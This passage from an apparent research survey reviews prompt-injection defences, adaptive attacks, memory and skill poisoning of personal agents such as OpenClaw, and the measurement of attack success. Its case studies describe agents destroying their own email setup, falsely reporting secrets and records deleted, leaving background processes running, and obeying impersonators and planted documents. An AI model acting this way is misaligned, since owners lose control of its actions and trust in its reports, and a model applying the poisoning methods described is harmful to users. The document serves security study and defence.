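Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences tuned to known attacks tend to block only those attacks. Later studies mostly support this, except for defences that do not depend on the model's own judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent adapted over hundreds of rounds to nine defensive set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such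 a check may be unusually well suited to protecting known secrets, since the code can be written to look for them.

Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, has also held up. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The study describes this result as suggestive because it tested only one adaptive attack, which was written by hand.

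A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED*, an October 2026 paper on training models to resist injections, tried an automated adaptive method, but in most set-ups it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as robustness and makes claims only about fixed attacks.

By November 2026, fixed attacks rarely worked against the strongest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the well-known fixed attacks stopped working on new frontier models around mid-2025. Injections taken from a large human competition, the Gray Swan Arena, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are existing injections tried on newer models, so the figure is better evidence of how attacks age than of how well the same people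 would do with new ones.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from teams of agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 invented scenarios, such as one in which an agent books a tutoring session and encounters an injection meant to make it record someone's vital signs. The attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust, and every target did worse against more capable attacking models.

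Their goals were deliberately harmless and unrelated to the user's task, to test whether a model can ignore planted instructions separately from whether it can recognise harm. A model that follows a planted instruction to record a stranger's pulse might still refuse to send away the user's money. The Gemini models also ran without their usual protections. The results are therefore good evidence that models still confuse data with instructions, but weaker evidence about how often a real attack would do damage.

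### What an outsider could do

All these tests are open to the objection that the tester knows too much. A real attacker may not know which defence is in place, cannot see the agent's internal steps and has fewer chances to practise. Few real attackers would get the feedback that some of these tests provided. Kurakin and colleagues let their attacking agents see partial scores and what the target did in response to each attempt, and the filters in the 2025 study returned their confidence scores.

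Nasr and colleagues defend the strong assumption by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works regardless of the attacker's current limits. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system is designed, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy can fail all at once. This is a good reason to use a well-informed attacker when deciding whether to trust a defence, but not to treat the resulting success rate as a forecast of what outsiders will achieve.

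Two experiments show roughly how much the extra knowledge helps. The first tested MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full details of its design.

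The second is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts injections while assuming the attacker has much less access and information. The attacker has no access to the model and does not know what the user will ask or which defence is running. It sees only how often its injections succeed, which a real thief could learn by watching payments arrive in an account. Five of the defences tested on a GPT-4o-mini agent had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker raised that rate against all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, it rose from 0% to 28%.

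That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against the same filter using its confidence scores to guide their attack. The experiments differed in other ways, so the scores may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company relying on PIGuard would be wrong to expect a success rate of either 0% or 71% from the kind of attacker AutoDojo models.

Even this attacker can keep trying new injections on the defended agent, which some outsiders cannot do. Someone who sends malicious emails to a company's assistant might be noticed and blocked after a few failures, unless they can buy access to the same product and practise on their own account first. None of these studies measures how many attempts a real attacker would get.

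Test tasks can also make attacks by outsiders look harder than they are. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action up to the content, for instance by telling the agent to follow whatever instructions are in an email, than when the user specified what to do. They point out that people usually delegate some details to an agent, so a benchmark full of precise instructions would understate the risk in ordinary use.

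## Agents with memory, accounts and several people to answer to

A personal assistant keeps notes about its owner, has access to several accounts and deals with whoever writes to it. All of this carries over from day to day, whereas an agent in AgentDojo starts each task afresh. An attack can therefore take effect long after the assistant read the hostile text.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, email, files and a scheduler. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with more than 220,000 installations. Its memory is a folder of text files containing long-term notes, daily logs, a profile of the owner, a description of the agent's character and its operating rules.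 OpenClaw loads the main files into the model's context in every session, and the agent can edit any of them, including the rules.

Suppose an agent reads a forum post on Monday and saves a false claim from it to memory, such as a new address for invoices. Nothing harmful happens that day, so a test that ends on Monday records a failed attack. The following week, the owner asks the agent to send an invoice, and the agent uses the false address from its notes. A filter on incoming content has nothing to block at that point, because the hostile text came in a week earlier.

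Permissions can accumulate in the same way. In one scenario that Wang and colleagues tested, the attacker gets a web address saved in the owner's profile as a backup location. When the owner later asks for a backup of some settings, the agent uploads login credentials to that address. The agent still treats credentials as sensitive, but the profile now lists the destination as approved.

An agent that several people can write to also has to work out whose instructions to follow, and it has little to go on except the text it receives. Other agents make this harder, because when one agent forwards a hostile instruction to another, the instruction arrives under the name of an agent the recipient already works with.

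### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* studied all of these problems together. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in early 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine that ran day and night. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, change any file in their workspace, and run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights.

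Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions (for Jarvis, the owner was a fictional person). Everyone else was a "non-owner". After the agents introduced themselves to the lab by email, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with them. Some made ordinary requests, and others tried to break the agents without following a fixed list of attacks.

The paper describes eleven cases in full, along with five in which an attack failed. One of the eleven is an example of successful cooperation, so the project website by Shapira and colleagues lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour.

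### The agent that disabled its own email

In the first case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Because its setup was incomplete, Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered partial solutions instead.

The researcher kept pressing, and Ash looked for other ways to delete the secret. It proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the reset was complete and the secret deleted.

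In fact, Ash had only removed the email program from its own machine. When its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the email was still there. The secret was no safer, and the owner had lost a working email assistant that had taken a long time to set up.

The request to keep a secret was harmless, and the agent asked before doing anything drastic. But it asked the researcher, who had no authority over the owner's email. It also gave a false account of the result, so anyone reading only the chat would have concluded that the deletion had worked. The owner's look at the mailbox, an outcome check, showed that it hadn't.

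### Work reported as done

In another case, Ash had made a real mistake by publishing a post that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash offered to remove the name. The researcher dismissed this and each later offer as inadequate, and Ash made larger and larger concessions. It removed the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed what it had changed, and finally agreed to leave the Discord server. But it refused to delete its entire memory file.

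Ash said that the record was gone. A second researcher then found that Ash could still identify the first, because the names had been removed from the files but remained in the conversation the model was still using. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It promised to leave, but only an administrator could remove it. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it could stay, and Ash immediately agreed.

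In another case, Ash was asked to watch a file for changes. It started two background programs with no stopping point, announced that the setup was complete and moved on, but the programs kept running on the owner's machine. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems but left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

The researchers had trouble following events too. They once shut down Flux because it seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another agent, and later learned that a person had been prompting the two every few messages. They then deliberately set up a loop by telling Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. The first version of the paper by Shapira and colleagues reports that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised version reports that it lasted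 about one hour, after which the agents cancelled their own scheduled tasks.

### Whose orders count

The agents carried out most non-owner requests that did not look harmful. A researcher who claimed to be in a hurry got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number contained in one of its owner's emails, but sent the whole email, including the number, when a non-owner asked for the email instead.

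In the most complete takeover, a researcher who was not Ash's owner began by repeatedly asking it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's, but Ash noticed because the account's permanent ID number had not changed.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation there, so it judged the sender's identity by the name and the tone of the messages. It agreed to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access. The check that had worked in the first channel would have stopped this, but nothing made the agent repeat it.

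A slower attack used Ash's memory. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the non-owner could still edit, and they later added "holidays" on which the agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down.

Ash refused about half the time when the researcher reminded it of the day's holiday. The researcher reworded the document after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and in every case Ash eventually complied. Ash sent manipulative emails to Flux and removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. Throughout, Ash's memory file held only a link, so a scan of the file for hostile instructions would have found none.

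### Where the agents held firm

In five cases the agents resisted:

- Ash refused to send other agents a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions. It also rejected instructions inside an image and false claims of special authority, across more than 14 variations.
- Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite flattery and assurances that it was a harmless exercise.
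- Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, even though it had already disclosed their contents to the same researcher.
- Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.
- Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and the two agreed to be more careful.

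The last two cases are weaker than they look. Doug and Mira checked the story about the stolen accounts by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would also have controlled. In the other case, Mira had already done what the researcher wanted before the warning came. Mira then promised not to do so again, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

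Most of the requests the agents refused looked like attacks: coded text, forged addresses, a stranger telling them to distrust their owner. They did much worse with requests that resembled ordinary office work. A tester who had tried only well-known injection tricks on Ash would have formed a good impression of it.

### What one counterexample can prove

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious faults exist, which takes only one concrete case. They did not try to estimate how often the faults occur, and nobody can work it out from their results, because the sixteen cases are a selection and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. Several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner without success before one of them found that a new channel would work. The website's totals therefore do not mean that the agents failed in ten out of sixteen attempts.

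The study also had no control conditions, such as making the same requests to an agent without memory or with fewer permissions, so it is hard to tell which part of the setup caused a given failure. Ash might have left its email program alone if it had been able to delete a single message. The cases cannot be used to compare the two models either. Eight of the ten vulnerabilities involved only agents running on Kimi K2.5, but twice as many agents ran on Kimi K2.5 as on the other model, and Ash alone appears in eight of the sixteen cases.

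The permissions were unusually broad. OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not meant for several users, and that owners should not let untrusted people contact an agent directly through channels like Discord. The researchers went against both points, and call the result a "homebrewed" system. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a carefully configured OpenClaw agent, but its findings are still relevant to one, since any agent that reads email takes in text from strangers.

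The agents also depended on humans to start most of their actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, and it can run tasks at set times, but scheduled tasks often failed until an upgrade partway through the study. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely set up such tasks unless their owners told them to. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do when left alone.

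### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering could probably fix it, and fundamental if fixing it may require a different kind of system. The lack of a private place for an agent to work is contingent, since a developer can add one. But the agent may still post private material in public if it doesn't keep track of who can see which channel, and that limitation could be fundamental. Many failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental.

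Their main example of a fundamental problem is that models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data, which is the weakness behind all prompt injection. They blame it for both the constitution attack and the impersonation in a new channel, and argue that it would persist even if an identity-checking system were added.

This seems too pessimistic about the impersonation. Ordinary software can compare a Discord ID with the owner's before a privileged command runs, however the model interprets the message. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent ID, though they note that this would only partly solve the problem on Discord and would be harder across many services. The constitution is a better example, because Ash was supposed to read documents and act on them, and it had helped write this one. Even if Ash had known who sent a message, it would still have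 had to decide whether to obey a document that had changed since it saved the link.

### The same request with and without poisoned state

Controlled experiments can show how much of the damage comes from what the agent has stored. Wang and colleagues ran one on a working OpenClaw installation with a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and real files. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as issuing refunds without review or emailing a passport scan to an outsider, and ran every test five times.

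They first made each request to an agent in its normal state, and then to one whose state they had poisoned. Each attack poisoned the agent's knowledge (a false memory), its identity (a false entry in the owner's profile or the agent's rules) or its capabilities (a malicious add-on skill). They poisoned the agent in one session and made the request in a later one, except in one group of knowledge attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked the accounts and files directly to see what it had done.

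| State of the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| False identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 acted on 80% of the false entries that the researchers had placed in its long-term memory file, but on only 40% of the false claims made earlier in the same conversation. It followed just 3.3% of the malicious instructions written into a skill's description, yet ran the harmful code inside a skill every time, because OpenClaw does not require the model to read a program before running it.

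Some of the increase over the normal state may come from the scoring. An agent with no backup address on file has to ask where to send a backup, and the researchers counted that question as resistance. The planted address removes this practical obstacle as well as making the request seem routine. The experiment also gave the attacker a strong position, because the researchers planted the false knowledge and identity entries by messaging the agent, and someone had to install the malicious skills.

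The attacker in *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has less access and can only write text that the agent might come across in its work, such as an email, a chat post, a forum answer or a marketplace listing. The agent reads the text during one task, and a new session then begins with the saved files but without the old conversation. In one scenario, the text presents copying in an extra email recipient as a standing rule, and the agent later does so on an unrelated message. Across four models, 372 of 480 attacks on an undefended OpenClaw agent succeeded (77.5%). When the attack only added a hidden recipient or destination, the user's own task could still succeed, with no obvious sign of a problem.

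Ma and colleagues also ran a small test of memory alone by saving a harmless note that asked for a short review of risks and assumptions in the agent's documents. The agent added the review in none of 30 tasks without the note and in 14 of 30 with it. A contrary instruction from the user brought the number back to zero, but users can give such an instruction only if they know what is in the memory.

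*From Storage to Steering* (2026) tests whether any retrieved memory, even harmless memory, can disrupt an agent's behaviour by comparing agents with no added memory, harmless memory and malicious memory. In one family of attacks, the success rate was zero in the first two conditions and between 97% and 100% in the third.

### Attacks that fail today and work tomorrow

A model that resists an injected instruction may still save it. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that had to work within one request with attacks that had to last until a later one. They tested seven models, mainly with tools simulated by another language model. Attacks within one request succeeded 8.8% of the time. Attacks that had to last succeeded 27.0% of the time when the planted instruction stayed in the conversation, 32.4% when it was saved in memory and 39.2% when it was saved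 in a skill.

False facts did more damage than instructions. They succeeded 14.1% of the time immediately, but 40.7% through memory, 58.8% through skills and 68.9% in the continuing conversation. In one example, the user asks the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent uses a product number that the attacker supplied and deletes the wrong item. Because the user asked for a deletion, an agent looking out for suspicious instructions has little reason to stop.

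Li and colleagues used a different attack template for each type of stored state, so these comparisons are not perfectly controlled. Still, the differences are large enough to make it risky to choose a model from single-request tests. With planted instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked safer than DeepSeek-R1 at first (6.2% versus 17.9%), but the order reversed once the instructions had passed into saved skills (92.6% versus 57.4%).

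The researchers also retested attacks that had failed even though the agent had saved the hostile text. They started a new session, which left the agent's memory intact, and made another ordinary request that could trigger the attack. For Qwen3.5-Plus with instructions in memory, the cumulative success rate among saved attacks rose from 41.0% to 85.6% with no further action by the attacker.

Some agents are harder to poison than this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often hostile content got into memory and how often it then affected a later session. On OpenClaw, 34% of attacks got into memory, and 17% of those affected a later session. On Hermes, another open-source agent, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw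 and 43% for Hermes.

This is far below the 77.5% in the *ZoneClaw* experiments, which also used OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues tested a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and often labelled the hostile text as untrusted, which probably lowered the rate. The two studies also describe OpenClaw's memory differently. Ma and colleagues relied on files that load automatically, whereas Dash and colleagues describe a memory that the agent must search. OpenClaw has both, so the danger of a false entry may depend heavily on where the agent saves it.

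Several attacks can also build up in one memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports on agents that faced different attacks in successive sessions. The results varied with the model and the order of the attacks, and in some sequences the first attack made the agent more resistant to the second. Testers therefore cannot predict what will happen to an agent over a month just by adding up the success rates of single attacks.

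### Protecting memory without freezing it

As a defence, Wang and colleagues told their agents to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions, and to wait for approval before saving it. This cut the share of malicious entries that got into the files from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut legitimate updates from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that current models cannot reliably tell malicious entries from legitimate ones. However, agents following this instruction should hold back legitimate updates too until the owner approves them, so the figures may overstate how much useful learning an attentive owner would lose. An owner who approved everything without reading it would lose the protection.

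Ma and colleagues built ZoneClaw, which lets the agent save what it reads but limits what the saved text can do. It puts claims from outside in an untrusted part of the memory, which the processes that plan and carry out tasks never read. A separate process can move a claim into trusted memory, but only after checking it against material that the attacker cannot edit. Successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480, while the agent did its ordinary work correctly in 458 of the 480 trials. Attackers who knew about the defence failed in all 30 attempts. That is encouraging, but it is a much weaker test than the adaptive attacks that broke earlier defences.

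### From one agent to the next

Agents can pass on useful knowledge. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug learned to download research papers and taught another agent, Mira, to do the same. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine was set up differently, so the two worked through the differences until an alternative succeeded.

Hostile material can spread the same way. Ash gave another agent the link to the corrupted constitution and explained what it meant, though nobody had asked it to. Anyone who could edit the document could now try to influence the second agent without contacting it.

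After the two-week period, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner again and described an invented emergency, with defamatory claims about a named person. Ash emailed a warning about it to its whole contact list, and within minutes participants in the study were asking about it. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, where it would have reached people outside the test. The post failed because Ash's account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

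These are single incidents, and they do not show how far an attack could spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes experiments with chains of agents, in which an attack could pass from one agent to the next up to five times and often reached most of the chain. Its estimates for a large population come from an epidemic model that assumes 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per cycle, and a clean-up rate of 5% per cycle. The experiments support the claim that an attack can spread through several agents, but the size of any real outbreak would depend on how often agents contact one another and how quickly their owners notice the attack.

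## Measuring what an attack did

When agents can act on files and accounts, testers need to check what changed as well as what the agent wrote. Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in its owner's mailbox, so a tester who scored only its replies would have recorded the wrong result. Attacks on AI-Q are easier to measure because it sends no emails and changes no accounts. Any harm it does is in the text of its reports, so Ghosh and colleagues could measure attacks by scoring that text.

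### Scoring AI-Q's text

At each of the three stages where AI-Q writes or revises text, an evaluation probe scored the output from 0 (the attack had no effect) to 1 (the attack fully succeeded). Ghosh and colleagues used four metrics:

| Metric | How it works | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Measures how much of an expected text appears in a long output | Revealing the system's standing instructions |
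| Exact match | Looks for a particular string | A specific phishing link |
| Judge | A language model applies written criteria and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 | False figures in a financial report |
| Refusal detection | Looks for typical refusal wording | An attack meant to stop AI-Q from doing its job |

Exact matching takes little compute and always gives the same answer, but it only works when the attacker's goal is a recognisable string. Other goals, such as a false claim about a medical treatment, can take many forms, so 17 of the 22 threat snapshots used the judge.

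*Spider-Sense* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, points out that detecting refusals by matching strings can't reliably distinguish a deliberate refusal from a technical failure, such as a tool call with an invalid setting. This weakness matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent can also download a malicious file without mentioning it in its final reply, so a search of the reply would miss a successful attack.

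### What happened along the workflow

Each of the 2,310 runs produced three scores, for a total of 6,930. For direct attacks, which are harmful requests, the average score barely changed, from 0.42 at the first summary to 0.44 in the final report. For indirect attacks, which use planted text, it fell from 0.38 to 0.17, so the later stages removed more than half of the risk.

Ghosh and colleagues write that the two later stages reduced the risk of indirect attacks by 68% and 65%, but these figures don't match the averages they report. Reductions of that size would lower the risk from a score of 0.38 to about 0.04 (0.38 × 0.32 × 0.35), while the reported final score is 0.17 (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65). The percentages appear to be the shares of risk that remained after each stage, which would make the actual reductions about 32% and 35%.

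They also say that the workflow amplifies direct attacks. A rise of 0.02 is weak evidence for that, especially with a judge that often disagreed with humans. It is safer to conclude that revising the report did not protect against harmful requests. Requests for unsafe research, for instance, scored about 0.6 at all three stages.

The difference probably arises because a direct request sets the topic of the report, so the agent develops it with every revision, whereas a planted link is unrelated to the topic and tends to get removed. The experiment can't confirm this, because the direct and indirect scenarios differed in their goals as well as their entry points. A harmful request and a planted link might have behaved differently even if both had come from the user.

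An average score is also different from a success rate. An average of 0.17 could mean that 17% of attacks fully succeeded, or that 34% half succeeded. The difference matters because a link without the user's details, which scores half, might still lead someone to a malicious site but wouldn't leak anything by itself.

### The average and the worst case

Ghosh and colleagues then tried a simple defence on four indirect scenarios, three involving links and one a fixed phrase. They told the model at the final stage not to include links or strings unrelated to the original topic. This cut the average score by about half, but at least one attack in every scenario still succeeded completely. The instruction named what these attacks try to add, so it would probably help less against other attacks.

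A defence can halve the average and leave the maximum unchanged because the maximum depends on how many times the attacker tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Each AI-Q scenario had 21 × 5 = 105 runs. If an attack succeeds 4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 105 runs is 1 − 0.96^105, or about 99%. If a defence halves the success rate to 2%, the chance is still 88%. But over ten attempts, the same defence lowers the chance from 34% to 18%, which helps against an attacker who can't try very often.

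The formula is only a rough guide to AI-Q, because the 105 runs consisted of 21 texts used five times each. If one text always worked and the other 20 never did, the average success rate would be under 5%, but the maximum would be 100%, and an attacker who found that text would succeed every time.

Differences between tasks cause a similar problem. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of five injected tasks on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would have succeeded almost 100% of the time.

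The formula overestimates what repeated attempts will achieve whenever tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example, one task succeeds 20% of the time and another never succeeds, so the average is 10%. After ten attempts at each, the first has an 89% chance of having worked at least once and the second still has none, so the true average is about 45%. Putting the 10% average into the formula gives 65%. After 100 attempts, the true average is 50%, while the formula gives nearly 100%.

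The same pattern appears in the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is close at ten attempts and badly wrong at 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which covers attacks on language models in general, handles this by giving each harmful request its own probability of success. It separates repeated attempts at one request from attempts that each use a new, randomly chosen request. The simple formula can use the average probability only when each attempt uses a new request.

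A company has to decide which kind of attacker it is worried about. At a success rate of 4.7%, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 different assistants would succeed about 47 times and wouldn't care much which assistants those were. The figures for repeated attempts are more relevant to an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, since they can only try again if an attempt fails.

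Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

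Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent might encounter, a rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. A real attacker, however, would look for the scenarios where the agent is weakest.

### Other ways to count attempts

Some researchers measure whether an agent holds up in every one of several trials. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, reports the ordinary attack success rate and an estimate of the probability that all of *k* trials succeed. For a task with *n* trials and *c* successes, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials.

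Suppose that success means resisting an attack, and that an agent resists in three of five trials, or 60%. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, three are pairs in which the agent resisted both times. Its estimated chance of resisting two attacks in a row is therefore 30%, which makes it look much less safe than the 60% figure does. The attacker has an estimated 70% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

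Another measure is the number of attempts the attacker needs. In the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams tried to get prompt injections past several defences. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 attempts before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as judge. So even if the same share of teams can beat two defences, one may take many more attempts than the other.

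These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so a defence that stopped all but the best teams could appear to take fewer attempts to break than it really did. The number of attempts also varied widely between teams. For the classifier, the standard deviation was 426, almost five times the average, which suggests that a few very persistent teams pulled the average up.

None of these counts measures how much damage an attack does. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate for stealing files can matter more than a high one for sending the harmless email.

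### How far to trust the judge

The judge scored most of the AI-Q scenarios, so its errors affect most of the results. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and gave it a narrow question and specific criteria for each scenario. It had to explain its reasoning and could choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. People also checked its scores while developing the tests.

The researchers then compared the judge's scores with human labels on 99 randomly chosen final reports. The two matched exactly on 76.8% of reports and were within half a point on 98%. The judge scored 9.1% of reports higher than the humans did and 14.1% lower. Its average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the humans, so it was slightly lenient towards AI-Q, but not by enough to change the overall findings.

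The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always answered 0.5 on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 would never be off by more than half a point. Exact agreement is more informative, but it also depends on the mix of labels. Since the human scores averaged 0.30, the humans must have given between 40% and 70% of the reports a zero, and a judge that gave every report a zero would have agreed with them that often.

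A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose a judge and a human each label 80% of outputs safe. By chance they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they actually agree 76.8% of the time, kappa is (0.768 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for the AI-Q judge could be much higher, but Ghosh and colleagues don't give the breakdown of labels needed to calculate it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compares a GPT-4o judge with human experts on 250 tasks for each of two agents, and reports kappa as well as raw agreement.

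The AI-Q study compared the judge with humans only on final reports. The claim that indirect attacks weaken along the workflow also depends on the judge's scores for earlier stages, for which the study made no such comparison.

Ghosh and colleagues list limits besides the absence of tool misuse. They did not measure whether AI-Q remained useful after they added the defensive instruction, and a model told to leave out unrelated links might also leave out good references. Text scores and judges cannot detect problems such as an agent quietly pursuing the wrong goal.

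The scores are for the version of AI-Q tested in 2025, which followed a fixed sequence of steps. According to the catalogue page for NVIDIA's *aiq-agent*, the current version has modular multi-agent workflows, so it may fail in different places.

### The second AI-Q study

In another experiment in the same paper, Ghosh and colleagues studied harmful requests from users. They chose 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate, violence and criminal planning, and used a language model to write 200 requests for each, which made 2,200 runs. They built the requests around real scientific topics in fields like neuroscience, so that a harmful question would look like part of a serious research project.

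Adding two defences to AI-Q reduced the share of successful attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 runs to 81. The defences were a set of safety rules in the prompts for the earlier stages and a small guard model, Qwen3Guard, which screened the final report. Some categories, including personal information and unauthorised advice, still needed more protection.

To follow an attack through the workflow, the researchers used a propagation rate:

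propagation rate = stages that show attack success / total stages.

The rate for each run is the share of five stages in which harmful content appeared. If it appeared only in the search queries, the first summary and the final report, the rate would be 3/5, or 60%. These rates were then averaged by category. The defences lowered the average in every category.

The propagation rate doesn't reflect which stages an attack reached. An attack that appeared in three early stages and disappeared before the final report would also score 60%, though the user would never see it. One that appeared only in the final report would score 20%. The rate can help developers find where to put a defence, but they have to read it together with the success rate for the final report.

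Measurement was less certain here than in the first study. Ghosh and colleagues tried three language models as judges, which all agreed on only 66% of cases. The researchers chose the judge with the fewest false alarms on a human-reviewed sample. It found successful attacks in 24% of the undefended runs, while Qwen3Guard, used as a judge, found them in 21%. The researchers had good reason not to use Qwen3Guard for the main results, since it would have been judging its own performance.

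A difference of that size between judges is too small to explain the drop to 3.7%. But Ghosh and colleagues do not describe adapting the attacks to the new defences, and fixed attacks often make a defence look better than it is. They also report minimal loss in task completion but give no figures, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

They released 10,796 traces from both studies, with the inputs, outputs and tool calls of each run:

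| Part of the dataset | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Content-safety tests | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The remaining 1,200 are additional runs, 800 with attacks and 400 without. Other researchers can use the traces to score the same outputs with a different judge, or to see where a particular attack disappeared. Finding out what a different model would have done after the attack would require running the workflow again.

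### Checking what changed

Text scores are a poor fit for an agent that can act. The Agent Security Bench (ASB), an established test set, includes 400 cases of injection through tool results. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains that ASB counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal appears in the transcript. A simulated tool returns that text when the agent calls it, so the text is reasonable evidence that the agent called the tool, but no account or file has changed.

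An outcome check tests whether the attack made its intended change to the environment, as AgentDojo's code does. Someone has to write a check for every attack goal, which takes a lot of work as the number of goals grows.

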